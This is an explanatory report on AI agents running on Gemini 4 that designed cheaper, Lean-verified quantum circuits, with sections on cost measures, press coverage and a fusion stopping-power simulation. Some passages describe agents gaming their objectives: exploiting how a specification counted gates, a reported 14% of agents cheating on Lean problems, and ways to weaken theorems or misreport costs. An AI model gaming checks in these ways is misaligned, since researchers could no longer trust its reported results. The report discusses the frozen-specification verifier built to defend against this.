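# Reception and implications of Gemini 4's cheaper quantum algorithms for useful quantum computing

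## What Google announced and how the cost of a quantum algorithm is counted

On 23 November 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its quantum computing group, Google Quantum AI, announced new versions of several known quantum algorithms that need fewer computing resources. A quantum algorithm is a procedure for a quantum computer, a machine that stores information in quantum systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits and that could one day solve some problems in physics and chemistry that ordinary computers cannot. Teams of AI agents designed the new versions. An agent is a language model, here Google's Gemini 4, that uses software tools to carry out a long task largely on its own. The agents also wrote mathematical proofs that each new version does its job with the stated resources, and a computer program checked these proofs step by step.

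Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) presented the work to general readers in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and 23 colleagues (2026) first posted the underlying paper, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, on 9 November, two weeks before the announcement, and posted a third version on 17 November. They start from the view that the arrival of useful quantum computing depends on better algorithms as much as on better hardware. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the resources can run on a smaller or slower machine, which engineers will probably build sooner.

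The paper has five main results. Three concern complete simulations, relevant to fusion energy, light-driven chemistry and the breakdown of medicines in the body. The other two improve general-purpose procedures, one for computing the arcsine function and one for searching an unsorted list. In the table, the figure before each arrow is the baseline, which is the best earlier estimate; the Google researchers updated some of these. The figure after the arrow is for the agents' circuit.

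| Problem | Logical qubits (Q) | T gates (T) | Spacetime cost (Q·T) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion: how hydrogen fuel slows an alpha particle (average per run) | 5,650 → 4,338 | 9.59 × 10¹¹ → 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ → 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8× |
| Photochemistry: motion of a light-sensitive molecule | 6,198 → 6,033 | 8.04 × 10¹¹ → 1.00 × 10¹¹ | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ → 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22× |
| Drug metabolism: energies of the enzyme cytochrome P450 | 481 → 333 | 2.26 × 10⁹ → 1.31 × 10⁹ | 1.09 × 10¹² → 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49× |
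| Arcsine routine | 245 → 100 | 440,576 → 3,698 | 1.08 × 10⁸ → 3.70 × 10⁵ | 290× |
| Parallel search | – | – | counted in rounds of queries instead | up to 2.57× |

All five are circuit designs that nobody has run on a quantum computer. Shirobokov and colleagues write that the three simulations still need far more resources than the first error-corrected machines will have.

### Logical qubits, T gates and spacetime cost

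An ordinary computer stores information in bits, which are either 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, which can also be in a combination of the two, called a superposition. Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), which describes similar work at another AI company, reports that existing machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms expected to outperform ordinary computers. These physical qubits, the hardware elements themselves, also make frequent errors, which would ruin a computation of a billion steps run directly on them.

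A quantum computer can correct errors by spreading the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, repeatedly measuring the group for signs of error, and repairing what it finds. If the hardware is good enough, a larger group gives a lower error rate. *Beyond NISQ* (Preskill, 2025), a published keynote address by a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, describes a test of this on Google's Willow chip. Increasing the code distance, a measure of how many errors the group can withstand, from 3 to 5 and then to 7 halved the logical error rate each time. The experiment protected only stored information, whereas a fault-tolerant quantum computer would have to keep correcting errors while it computes.

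A program for such a machine takes the form of a circuit, a sequence of elementary operations called gates. Clifford gates, such as the CNOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1, need relatively few resources. Control software can keep track of many of them without touching the qubits, or can merge them into measurements that the machine performs anyway. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a circuit that contains only Clifford gates, so a useful quantum algorithm needs another kind of gate, which in most designs is the T gate. To perform a T gate, the machine uses up a "magic state", a specially prepared qubit that takes a lot of space and time to make with high quality. Ruiz and Laakkonen (2025) estimate that a T gate takes roughly a hundred times the resources of a CNOT between neighbouring qubits, though they note recent progress in reducing this figure.

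For this reason, researchers who estimate the resources an algorithm needs usually count the T gates and ignore the Clifford gates. Many published estimates count Toffoli gates instead. A Toffoli gate flips a third qubit when two others are both 1, and quantum arithmetic uses it heavily. The Google paper counts each Toffoli gate as four T gates, assuming the circuit can clear the temporary result with a measurement, which requires no further T gates.

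The paper's main measure then multiplies two numbers:

spacetime cost = Q × T

Here Q is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment, including the scratch qubits (ancillas) that hold intermediate results, and T is the total number of T gates. If the machine produces magic states at a steady rate and consumes them one after another, T determines how long the computation takes and Q determines how much of the machine it occupies. Multiplying them therefore gives a rough measure of the space the computation uses times how long it uses it.

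The product of logical qubits and T gates can fall much more than the number of qubits does. Suppose an old circuit needs 1,000 logical qubits and 10 billion T gates, for a product of 10¹³, and a new one needs 800 logical qubits and 1 billion T gates, for a product of 8 × 10¹¹. The product has fallen by a factor of 12.5, but the qubit count has fallen by only a fifth. On a machine that performs a million T gates a second, the running time drops from nearly three hours to about 17 minutes, but a machine with 800 logical qubits is not much easier to build than one with 1,000. The fusion result follows this pattern closely. Its 11.8-fold reduction comes from about nine times fewer T gates and 1.3 times fewer qubits, so the new circuit still needs more than three-quarters as many qubits as the old one.

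Multiplying qubits by T gates gives a search program a single number to lower, and it discourages the program from saving on one by using far more of the other. If the target had been T gates alone, the agents could have saved gates by adding qubits without limit, for example to hold ever larger lookup tables. They could also have kept recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them if the target had been qubits alone, which would have taken far more gates.

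This measure suits some kinds of hardware less well. A machine with many magic-state factories can perform T gates in parallel, so its running time depends on the longest chain of T gates that must run in sequence rather than on the total. Other designs can store idle qubits in compact memory, where they use fewer resources than active ones. Shirobokov and colleagues also expect qubits to be scarcer than gates on early machines, which would make equal weighting wrong there. They respond that each of the three simulation circuits reduces both Q and T, and is therefore an improvement under any measure that rises with both. This is right, but it doesn't establish the size of the improvement. If only qubits were counted, the 11.8 would fall to 1.3, and the 8.22 for the photochemistry simulation would fall to 1.03.

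### How the agents worked

Programmers normally test a program by running it, but they cannot test a large quantum circuit this way. According to *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), a direct test can require either a working large-scale quantum processor or a classical simulation whose computing requirements grow exponentially. Some circuits can be tested classically, as when the Google agents first ran their arcsine circuits on a fast simulator that handles a restricted set of gates, but simulating thousands of logical qubits is out of reach. Google's researchers therefore asked for proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a user states a theorem and writes its proof. A small trusted program accepts the proof only if every step follows.

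Work on each problem began with people. Researchers wrote a specification, a file in Lean that fixes what a circuit has to do and how to count its cost. The file has gaps where the circuit itself, the number of scratch qubits and the proofs should go. For the fusion and photochemistry simulations, the central requirement has this form:

‖ W(|ψ⟩ ⊗ |0…0⟩) − e^(iφ) (e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩) ⊗ |0…0⟩ ‖ ≤ ε

Here |ψ⟩ is the starting state of the simulated system, |0…0⟩ is the scratch qubits, all set to zero, and W is the operation the agents' circuit performs. The Hamiltonian, H, describes the system's energy mathematically, and e^(−iHt)|ψ⟩ is the system's exact state after time t. The factor e^(iφ) is an overall phase that no measurement can detect. The inequality requires the circuit's output to lie within a distance ε, here one hundredth, of the exact answer, with every scratch qubit back at zero up to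 the same tolerance. This must hold for every permitted starting state, which is a much stronger requirement than passing any number of tests. The scratch qubits must return to zero because any information left in them would stay entangled with the output and could spoil later steps.

To make such statements provable, the Google team built a library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Its core is a version of Hoare logic, a method from the 1960s for reasoning about ordinary programs, where a typical theorem has the form "if condition A holds before the program runs, condition B holds after it". A quantum state can satisfy a condition to a degree between 0 and 1, so the quantum version states that B holds at the end to at least the degree that A held at the start. The prover starts from the desired end condition and works backwards through the program, one instruction at a time, to find what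 must be true at the beginning. The library also counts the gates. Measurements add nothing to the total, and where later gates depend on a measurement's outcome, the library uses the outcome with the highest gate count.

Each researcher then set up an independent team of agents. Some teams were a single agent improving one circuit, while others were hierarchies in which different agents designed subroutines, analysed errors and wrote proofs. *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents ran on the Gemini 4 Carbon models. The agents could use any tools during the search, including numerical optimisation and informal derivations in English. In this study the researchers put what they knew about the physics into the specification and did not steer the agents during a search, although the set-up would allow it.

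The teams had two ways to exchange ideas. The first was a shared wiki with the best verified circuit for each problem, reusable pieces of proof, and notes that sorted ideas into verified, promising and dead ends. A new circuit normally entered the wiki only if it cut the cost by at least 5%, so that other teams did not waste effort adapting to trivial updates. One note on a dead end, with a proof that a tempting shortcut could not work, stopped two proposals from other teams. The second was a "conference" every four hours, an online forum where agents proposed unproved ideas and criticised those of other teams.

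Shirobokov and colleagues tried to measure how much this exchange contributed. They traced each verified gain to the place where its new idea first appeared, then averaged the shares over the three simulations. Ideas from within a team accounted for 61% of the cost reduction, conferences for 24%, and other teams' wiki entries or proof files for 15%. The total share from outside the team ranged from 13% in the fusion problem to 63% in the enzyme problem. They warn that a single proof often mixes ideas from several sources, and the figures do not show how well isolated teams would have done with the same computing time.

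An agent told to lower a circuit's cost may lower the figure without improving the circuit, by weakening the theorem it is supposed to prove, changing a definition the theorem depends on, adding a convenient axiom or misreporting the cost. The team therefore made sure the agents could not tamper with the final check. A separate verifier replays every submission in a clean environment and compares it with a frozen copy of the specification. It accepts the submission only if the theorems and all the definitions they depend on match the frozen copy, the proofs have no gaps and use only Lean's standard axioms, and the proved cost equals the claimed one. Cost figures that agents reported without such a proof were used only to guide the search.

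### What a proof establishes and what it leaves open

A submission that passes the verifier gives very strong assurance that the circuit meets the specification with the stated number of logical qubits and T gates. No referee has to read the agents' reasoning, but people still have to read the specification because it may contain loopholes. The paper describes routine flawed submissions, with broken proofs or inaccurate estimates, which the verifier or the other teams caught. But some agents exploited the specifications themselves. In one case they took advantage of the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, which lowered the official cost without improving the circuit. The verifier could not catch this because the circuit satisfied the specification as written, so researchers and agent teams had to notice the problem and revise the specification.

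In the enzyme problem, the circuit has to estimate the energy of a molecule, and the researchers closed a loophole in advance. If the specification covered only the lowest energy state, a designer could pass with a circuit that has no gates, by writing a value close enough to the right answer into the fixed formula that turns measurements into energies. So the specification requires the same circuit to work for every state within a range of energies, which a constant answer can't do. A less careful author might have missed this loophole, and no mechanical test can confirm that a specification has none left.

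A specification can also be too strict. The photochemistry specification follows the earlier estimate so that the comparison is fair, and it requires the right behaviour on all input states, including some that no real collection of electrons could be in. Agents therefore cannot save resources by ignoring those states.

The choice of physical model is also outside the proof. Lean can confirm that a circuit reproduces the consequences of a given Hamiltonian, but physicists and chemists must judge whether that Hamiltonian describes the real material well enough and whether the answer is valuable. The enzyme model, for instance, leaves out electron orbitals whose combined effect is larger than one of the energy gaps that chemists want to determine, so even a perfect solution of the model would not determine that gap. The resource estimates for all three simulations, like earlier estimates, exclude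 the work of preparing a realistic starting state.

One of the certified circuits, the one for photochemistry, has not been fully specified. It contains more than three million rotations, each with its own angle. The Lean proof shows that suitable angles exist and bounds their cost, but does not list them. A known method can compute them in reasonable time, but nobody has done so at this scale. The baseline circuit has the same shortcoming, so this does not affect the comparison.

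An 11.8-fold improvement is the ratio of a baseline cost to the new cost, and the Lean proof covers only the new cost. The baselines come from earlier papers, and the Google researchers adjusted them in two of the three simulations. These adjustments mostly made the reported improvements smaller, because the researchers applied later advances to the old photochemistry and enzyme estimates before comparing. In the enzyme case, this roughly halved the baseline. That is good practice, but which earlier ideas belong in a baseline remains a matter of judgement.

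Finally, the count stops at logical qubits. It leaves out the physical qubits that make up each logical one, the layout of the chip, and the movement of information across it. Shirobokov and colleagues list extending their specifications to error-correcting codes and physical layout as future work. Until someone does this, the size of the machine needed to run a verified circuit will still come from conventional estimates.

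### Three sizes of fault-tolerant machine

Preskill proposed naming future quantum machines by the number of operations they can complete before errors take over, which helps in judging how far away these circuits are. The first goal is the "megaquop" machine, which could perform about a million quantum operations. A typical program for it would run for 10,000 steps on 100 logical qubits. An error rate of about one in a million per logical operation would be enough. Preskill's rough guess is that tens of thousands of good physical qubits could suffice, or hundreds for each logical qubit. He gave no date for such a machine and would not promise that it will have commercial uses. He said that important applications in chemistry typically need long circuits and are likely to stay out of reach for a while.

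Preskill's long-term goal is the fault-tolerant application-scale quantum computer, or FASQ, a machine that can run a wide variety of useful applications. He gave no numbers for it, but Shirobokov and colleagues did, using published resource estimates. They also added a medium-term machine that comes before it. Because the estimates disagree, each boundary between stages is a range with a midpoint.

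| Machine | Logical qubits | T gates | Q·T at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | about 100 in Preskill's example | about 10⁶ operations of all kinds | – |
| Medium-term | 1,000 (range 500 to 2,000) | 10⁹ (range 3 × 10⁸ to 3 × 10⁹) | 10¹² |
| Application-scale | 10,000 (range 5,000 to 20,000) | 10¹¹ (range 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹) | 10¹⁵ |

A medium-term machine has to complete about 10¹² logical operations, a million times as many as an early one, and its error rate per operation has to be a million times lower. If each increase in code distance only halved the error rate, as on the Willow chip, this would take about twenty more increases, each requiring more physical qubits. Preskill hopes that with better hardware, each increase will reduce the error rate further.

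Each band sets separate limits on qubits and T gates, and a circuit has to meet both. A circuit with 6,000 logical qubits and 100 million T gates would have a spacetime cost of 6 × 10¹¹, below the medium-term midpoint of 10¹². It would still not run on a medium-term machine, which has at most 2,000 logical qubits.

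## Press coverage and the figure of 290

The announcement seems to have received little press coverage. News searches turn up small technology sites such as Unite.AI, the Chinese portal Phoenix and the aggregator Digg, but no large Western newspaper, science magazine or quantum trade publication.

The earliest report was probably *AI-agents van Google vinden zuinigere programma's voor toekomstige kwantumcomputers* (2026), which the Dutch site WATTBA published less than an hour and a half after Google's post. Phoenix (凤凰网) published *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026) a few hours later. About ten minutes after that, the Brazilian site Google Discovery published Fraga's *Agentes de IA da DeepMind encontram ganhos de velocidade quânticos verificados* (2026), whose summary gives the 11.8-fold saving for fusion. Faisal wrote about the result for the Pakistani site Paktechstan on 24 November. On 25 November,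 Radar Digital published *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026), and Labomaru (らぼまる) published a short item in Japanese, *Google DeepMind、Gemini 4で量子アルゴリズム改善論文を発表* (2026).

The reports differed in their headlines and in how they treated Google's warning that the first error-corrected machines will be unable to run the simulations.

| Report | Figure in the headline | Google's warning about early machines |
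|---|---|---|
| WATTBA | none | in the first paragraph, and again at the end |
| Phoenix | computing efficiency up to 290 times higher | near the end, in bold |
| Faisal | quantum algorithms up to 290 times cheaper | absent |
| Radar Digital | quantum operations up to 290 times more efficient | in the last paragraph |
| Labomaru | none, though the picture shows 290 | absent |

Phoenix, Faisal, Radar Digital and Labomaru quoted nobody outside Google. Labomaru's item lists five points, each paired with a sentence from Google's post. Faisal came closest to an independent assessment, pointing out that the figures are estimates for future machines and that the authors partly built the baselines themselves, so other researchers will want to check the comparisons. He also reported that Google guarded the proof checks carefully because, in a September experiment, 14% of agents cheated on Lean mathematics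 problems when left to themselves.

Google has put its Lean library, the specifications and the verified circuits on GitHub, so outsiders can recheck the new circuits' resource requirements. They would have to examine the baselines by hand.

Three of the five headlines in the table apply the figure of 290 to quantum algorithms, operations or computing in general. Phoenix gave its article two titles. The one in the browser tab correctly applies the figure to a "basic arithmetic routine", but the one above the text applies it to computing efficiency as a whole. Someone who read only the second might think that a useful fusion simulation had become 290 times easier.

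### What became 290 times cheaper

The figure of 290 refers to a routine that computes the arcsine function. Many quantum algorithms store a number y as a string of bits and later convert it into an amplitude, which determines how likely a measurement is to give a particular result. To do this, they compute the angle whose sine is y, arcsin(y), and rotate a qubit through it. Algorithms that load probability distributions or solve systems of linear equations use this conversion. Shirobokov and colleagues note that computing the arcsine often accounts for most of the resource-intensive gates in the conversion.

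Their specification calls for a 25-bit input, with one bit for the sign, one for the whole-number part and 23 for the fraction. For each of the 16,777,217 possible inputs from −1 to 1, it allows an error of at most 1.25 × 10⁻⁷, slightly more than the smallest difference the output can represent.

A simple polynomial fits arcsine badly near −1 and 1, where its graph becomes vertical. The baseline, a 2018 construction by Häner, Roetteler and Svore, uses a cubic polynomial for inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and a formula containing a square root for other inputs. The circuit computes the square root by repeated approximation, which takes more than two-thirds of the T gates.

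The agents' circuit avoids the square root. It sets the sign aside, since arcsin(−y) = −arcsin(y), and splits the answer into y itself and a remainder. It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into 440 intervals that become narrower towards 1, and on each interval approximates the remainder by a quadratic:

A + Bt + Ct²

Here t is the position within the interval. The circuit finds which interval the input falls in, looks up A, B and C in a table and evaluates the formula. It erases each coefficient right after its last use and reuses the qubits, so it needs only 50 scratch qubits on top of the 50 that hold the input and output.

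The figure of 290 is the reduction in the arcsin routine's spacetime cost. The T gates fell by a factor of 119 and the qubits by a factor of 2.45, so a machine that performs its T gates one after another would run the routine about 119 times faster. Google's announcement, as Labomaru quotes it, describes the result as "a 290x speedup for arcsin", and both WATTBA and Phoenix wrote that the routine had become 290 times faster.

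The choice of baseline also affects the figure of 290. It understates the improvement in two ways. The resource estimate for the 2018 circuit is a lower bound, because it omits the steps that join the two methods, and the circuit's error is about 10⁻⁶, eight times what the new specification allows. But better square-root circuits have appeared since 2018. In a footnote, Shirobokov and colleagues estimate that using a recent one could reduce the baseline by up to a factor of three, which would lower the 290 to about 100. They updated the photochemistry and enzyme baselines before comparing, so updating this one too would have been more consistent.

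Google had already advertised a more than 100-fold saving on arcsine when it launched its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. If that figure and the figure of 290 use the same baseline, the November circuit is less than three times better than the October one.

### How much the proofs contributed

Ordinary testing achieved more for arcsine than for any of the other four results. The agents began with a restricted set of gates called kickmix. If the input to a kickmix circuit is a definite string of bits, it stays one throughout, apart from a possible change of sign, so an ordinary computer can simulate and test the circuit in seconds. The agents turned to the Lean library only later, at first still with gates that kickmix allows.

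| Arcsine circuit | Logical qubits | T gates | Q·T | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 baseline | 245 | 440,576 | 1.08 × 10⁸ | – |
| Search with numerical tests | 102 | 4,884 | 498,168 | 217× |
| Search with Lean, restricted gates | 100 | 4,152 | 415,200 | 260× |
| Search with Lean, wider set of gates | 100 | 3,698 | 369,800 | 292× |

In the main text, Shirobokov and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to 415,200 to numerical testing. The table follows their more detailed appendix, which separates the two steps. Testing alone had thus reduced the routine's resource requirements by a factor of 217. The work in Lean removed about a quarter of what remained, and only the final 11% depended on gates that the fast tests cannot handle.

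Gu and colleagues had already used language models to propose circuits and an automatic evaluator to check and score them. In seven of their eight tasks, which included numerical computation and chemistry, the resulting circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than the best earlier ones.

The final 11% came from the table lookup. Each bit of a coefficient depends only on the interval's number. The circuit can compute the bit by multiplying together some of that number's bits, adding up the products, and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. The kickmix circuit uses four T gates for each product. The improved circuit puts the coefficient's qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1, then uses T gates to shift the phase of one part relative to the other according to the products. It then makes the two parts interfere, which leaves the qubit holding the correct bit.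 This takes 16 T gates for seven products instead of 28. The kickmix simulator cannot simulate the superposition, so the agents had to prove that the method works.

Faisal's headline links the figure of 290 to the proofs. The finished circuit has a complete proof, but most of the reduction came before Lean was used. The three simulations are better evidence for the value of proofs because their circuits are far too large to test.

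### Why the saving does not carry over to the simulations

A cheaper routine helps a larger program only to the extent that the program spends its resources on that routine. Suppose a program spends a fraction f of its T gates on a routine, and the routine then needs s times fewer. The program's total number of T gates falls by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

For arcsine, the reduction factor s is 119. A program that uses a tenth of its T gates for arcsine would see its total T-gate count fall by a factor of 1.11, and one that uses half of them for arcsine would see it fall by a factor of 1.98. A program would have to use about 90% of its T gates for arcsine to match the ninefold reduction that the agents achieved for fusion.

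The saving in qubits carries over even less reliably. The new arcsine routine needs 145 fewer qubits than the old one, but this lowers Q for the whole program only if the program's qubit use peaks during the arcsine step.

For the fusion, photochemistry and enzyme simulations, the agents found savings in the simulation circuits, for example in how they handle the forces between particles. The reduction factors of 11.8, 8.22 and 2.49 already cover the complete circuits, so they should not be multiplied by 290. The baselines were also harder to beat, because they rest on estimates published between 2024 and 2026, which probably contained fewer easy savings than an arithmetic circuit from 2018.

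### The parallel search result

Several reports also mentioned a 2.57-fold improvement to Grover's algorithm, a 1996 method for finding a marked item in an unsorted list. An ordinary computer has to check the items one by one, which takes half a million checks on average for a list of a million. Grover's algorithm needs about 785. Each check is a query to a subroutine called the oracle, which recognises a marked item.

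In the parallel version, the computer makes m queries in each round, and the list of N items contains k marked ones. The standard number of rounds needed to find any one of them is

(π/4) × √(N / (m·k))

The agents lowered the constant in front of the square root. The square root remains, as it must in every quantum search algorithm, so a list four times as long still takes twice as many rounds.

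Shirobokov and colleagues compared the new circuits with the best published methods for 121 combinations of m and k, each ranging from 1 to 1,024. They required every algorithm to succeed with certainty and scored it by its average number of rounds on very long lists. When only one item is marked, the new circuits match the best earlier methods. With several marked items and several queries per round, they reduce the rounds needed to find any one marked item by a factor of up to 1.22. The factor of 2.57 is the best case for a different task, finding all the marked items. Radar Digital correctly reported that this gain applies to finding all the items, and only under certain conditions.

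Part of the improvement comes from combining methods that other researchers had published, but the largest gains rely on a new one. The earlier approach, by Grover and Radhakrishnan, divides the list at random into m blocks and searches them in parallel. Nobody knows in advance how many marked items each block contains, and a quantum search tuned to the wrong number can miss them. The method therefore must search each block repeatedly, first assuming many marked items, then fewer, down to one.

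The agents' circuit holds a superposition of all possible sets of m candidates, without dividing the list. Each round of queries flips the sign of the sets that contain an odd number of the items still to be found. Between rounds, a fixed operation shifts the superposition towards sets that contain all of those items. A last round of queries then records those items together. This works when each round has at least as many queries as there are marked items.

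The 2.57 comes from a score that counts only rounds of queries and ignores all other operations, so the number of T gates might fall by less, or even rise, if the extra steps between queries need many of them. Faisal's point about baselines also applies here, because Grover and Radhakrishnan gave only the general rate of growth for the last stage of their method. The Google researchers had to supply a concrete schedule before they could calculate a number to compare with.

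### The conflicting figures for fusion

Google's blog post gives the saving for the fusion simulation as 11.8-fold, but figures of 12, 11 and 10.9 have also appeared, mostly because the paper's results changed between versions. The version dated 10 November has slightly weaker results than the third version, posted on 17 November, whose figures match the blog post.

| Result | Version dated 10 November | Version of 17 November |
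|---|---|---|
| Fusion, detailed figure | 10.9× | 11.8× |
| Fusion, rounded in the abstract | 11× | 12× |
| Fusion, logical qubits | 4,374 | 4,338 |
| Photochemistry | 8.08× | 8.22× |
| Enzyme | 2.49× | 2.49× |
| Parallel search, best case | 2.55× | 2.57× |

The fusion baseline is the same in both versions, 5.42 × 10¹⁵, so the difference comes entirely from the new circuit. The new circuit's figure fell from 4.98 × 10¹⁴ to 4.59 × 10¹⁴, mainly because it uses about 7% fewer T gates. The photochemistry and search results also improved, which suggests the researchers replaced several circuits with better ones found in the meantime. The researchers' own posts about the work also used "up to 10 times", a looser rounding of the same result.

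## The fusion simulation: how hydrogen fuel slows alpha particles

Of the three simulations, the agents made their largest saving in a calculation of stopping power, the average force with which a material slows a charged particle passing through it. This force equals the energy the particle loses per unit of distance. Stopping power matters for radiation damage in spacecraft, some cancer treatments and laser-driven fusion, the case Google's researchers chose.

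### Why fusion researchers need stopping power

In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a fuel pellet of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until nuclei fuse. Each reaction releases a neutron and an alpha particle, which consists of two protons and two neutrons and starts with an energy of 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV). Most neutrons escape, but the alpha particle is electrically charged and gives up energy to the electrons around it. This heats the fuel and leads to more reactions. *Experimental discrimination of ion stopping models near the Bragg peak* explains that the heating has to outweigh all the fuel's energy losses.

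To predict how much energy an alpha particle deposits, modellers add up the stopping power S along its path:

energy lost = ∫ S(x) dx

*Proton stopping measurements at low velocity in warm dense carbon* (Malko, Cayzac and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of sum to compare measurements with theory. Stopping power depends on the particle's speed and the material's density and temperature. All three change along the particle's path, so modellers need stopping-power values for many combinations.

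Decades of experiments have produced tables of stopping powers for materials at ordinary temperatures and pressures. But a fusion pellet on its way to ignition passes through a state called warm dense matter, in which electric forces between particles are strong and the electrons' quantum behaviour matters as much as their heat. Rubin, Berry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* that laboratories can create this state only briefly and in uneven samples, and that each set of experiments covers a narrow range of speeds and conditions. Most measurements in plasmas are at high speeds, where theory and data agree. Theories are least certain near the Bragg peak, the speed at which stopping is strongest, and the Bragg peak experiment ruled out several standard models there.

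Calculations have to fill the gaps, and the exact calculation is impossible on an ordinary computer. On the Google paper's grid, each electron can have about 250,000 momenta, and for 218 electrons the number of combinations has hundreds of digits. The most detailed practical method is time-dependent density functional theory (TDDFT), which lets each electron respond to an approximate average of the others. In one year, two of Rubin's co-authors used about 300,000 processors for 14 days on such calculations, or roughly 100 million processor hours. Nobody knows quite how large the error in these calculations is, because there are few experiments to compare with and no reliable way to reduce the error step by step, so fusion researchers often check one approximate model against another.

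### The simulated system and the older estimate

The system in the Google paper is a cube about 0.7 nanometres wide that contains one alpha particle, 218 electrons and 216 protons. The alpha particle carries two positive charges, so the cube is neutral. The cube repeats in every direction, and a particle that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. This lets a small sample represent a larger piece of fuel. The density is about 1 gram per cubic centimetre, roughly that of water.

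The protons stay fixed because they would hardly move during even the longest run, which covers a quarter of a femtosecond (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). Real fuel contains deuterium and tritium, but their nuclei have the same charge as a proton, so they affect the electrons in the same way as long as they don't move.

In TDDFT calculations, the alpha particle usually moves at a fixed speed, so the forces on the electrons change with time in a prescribed way. Rubin and colleagues instead made the alpha particle part of the quantum system. This keeps the Hamiltonian constant, which allows much simpler quantum algorithms. In each run, the quantum computer prepares a starting state, simulates its evolution for a chosen time and measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy. Each measurement gives one partly random value and ends the run, so the protocol uses 50 runs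 for each of ten evolution times. The stopping power comes from how fast the average energy falls.

The 2023 preprint by Rubin and colleagues appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, and the Google researchers took their baseline from that version. Rubin, Khattar and Babbush co-wrote both this paper and the new one, so they know the older estimate well, but they are also partly comparing the new work with their own earlier work.

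The baseline circuit consists of walk steps. It writes the Hamiltonian as a weighted sum of simple operations that a quantum computer can perform, and the sum of the weights' absolute values is called λ. A single walk step can apply only the Hamiltonian divided by λ, so a larger λ means that each step moves the simulation forward by less. To simulate a time t, the circuit needs roughly

number of walk steps ≈ λ × t

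plus a small correction for accuracy. In the baseline, λ is 1,744,784 in atomic units. The ten simulated times run from 1 to 10 atomic units and average 5.5, which gives about 9.6 million walk steps per run. Each takes 24,980 Toffoli gates, or four times as many T gates:

9.60 × 10⁶ × 24,980 × 4 ≈ 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates

The 2023 preprint lists a total of 2 × 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates for all 500 runs, over 1,600 times the 1.2 × 10¹⁴ in Google's baseline. The preprint's total doesn't follow from its own formula, which gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ with the parameters listed there. Shirobokov and colleagues recalculated the total from the formula in the published version, which has half as many steps. This was a cautious choice of baseline, because they could have reported an improvement of nearly 20,000-fold if they had copied the preprint's total.

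### How the saving reaches 11.8

The agents' circuit also consists of walk steps, but its λ is only about 135,600. It needs an average of 747,000 steps per run, each with about 141,500 T gates:

7.47 × 10⁵ × 141,500 ≈ 1.06 × 10¹¹ T gates

Setting up each run adds another 59,600 T gates, too few to affect the total.

| Average per run | Baseline | Agents' circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk steps | 9.60 × 10⁶ | 7.47 × 10⁵ | 12.8 times fewer |
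| T gates per walk step | 99,920 | about 141,500 | 1.42 times more |
| T gates | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.07 times fewer |
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.30 times fewer |
| Spacetime cost (Q·T) | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times lower |

Dividing 12.8 by 1.42 gives the roughly ninefold saving in T gates. Multiplying that by the 1.3-fold saving in qubits gives 11.8.

The qubit count could not fall much further because most of the qubits store the particles. Each electron takes 18 qubits, six for each of the three directions of its momentum, and the alpha particle takes 24. Together they take 3,948 qubits in each circuit. The agents could cut only the scratch qubits, which they reduced from 1,702 to 390. Part of that reduction came from teams improving one another's work. Two teams, with advice from a third, narrowed a scratch register that all the subroutines share from 288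 qubits to 231 over five versions, and later versions narrowed it to about 210.

### Moving the electrons to a grid in space

Rubin and colleagues found that each walk step uses most of its gates to swap electrons in and out of a work area. They thought a large improvement was unlikely without changing how the simulation represents the particles. The agents changed the representation for part of each step. Each step then required more computation, but the simulation needed fewer steps, so the total computation fell.

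Over 90% of the old λ comes from forces between pairs of particles. The 47,088 electron-proton pairs and 23,653 electron-electron pairs add 22.53 units per pair. These contributions are large because λ has to cover every state the qubits can represent, including absurd ones in which all 218 electrons are in the same place.

The baseline describes the electrons by their momenta throughout. In every walk step, the agents' circuit uses a quantum Fourier transform to describe the electrons by their positions on a spatial grid instead, applies the forces that involve electrons, and then transforms the electrons back. The kinetic energy and the force between the alpha particle and the protons stay in the momentum description. This change alone halves each pair's contribution to λ, to 11.3 units, but the extra gates in each step cancel the gain.

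The main saving comes from the Pauli exclusion principle, which is easy to use once the electrons have positions. It forbids two electrons with the same spin from being in the same state. Electrons have only two spin directions, so a grid point can hold at most two of them. A circuit that relies on this limit doesn't have to set aside weight for three or more electrons at the same point.

Suppose that a proton exerts a force on electrons at a nearby grid point, with an energy of size v for each electron. If n electrons are there, the total is v × n. The circuit makes two branches of a superposition and, for each electron at the point, multiplies one branch by i (the square root of −1) and the other by −i. The average of the two branches is then

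(iⁿ + (−i)ⁿ) / 2 = cos(πn/2)

This average is 1 for no electrons, 0 for one and −1 for two, so it always equals 1 − n. Since v × n equals v − v × (1 − n), the circuit can drop the constant v, which changes only the undetectable overall phase, and apply the rest. The average never exceeds 1 in size, so this point adds v to λ only once. Without the rule, it would add v once for every electron that could be there.

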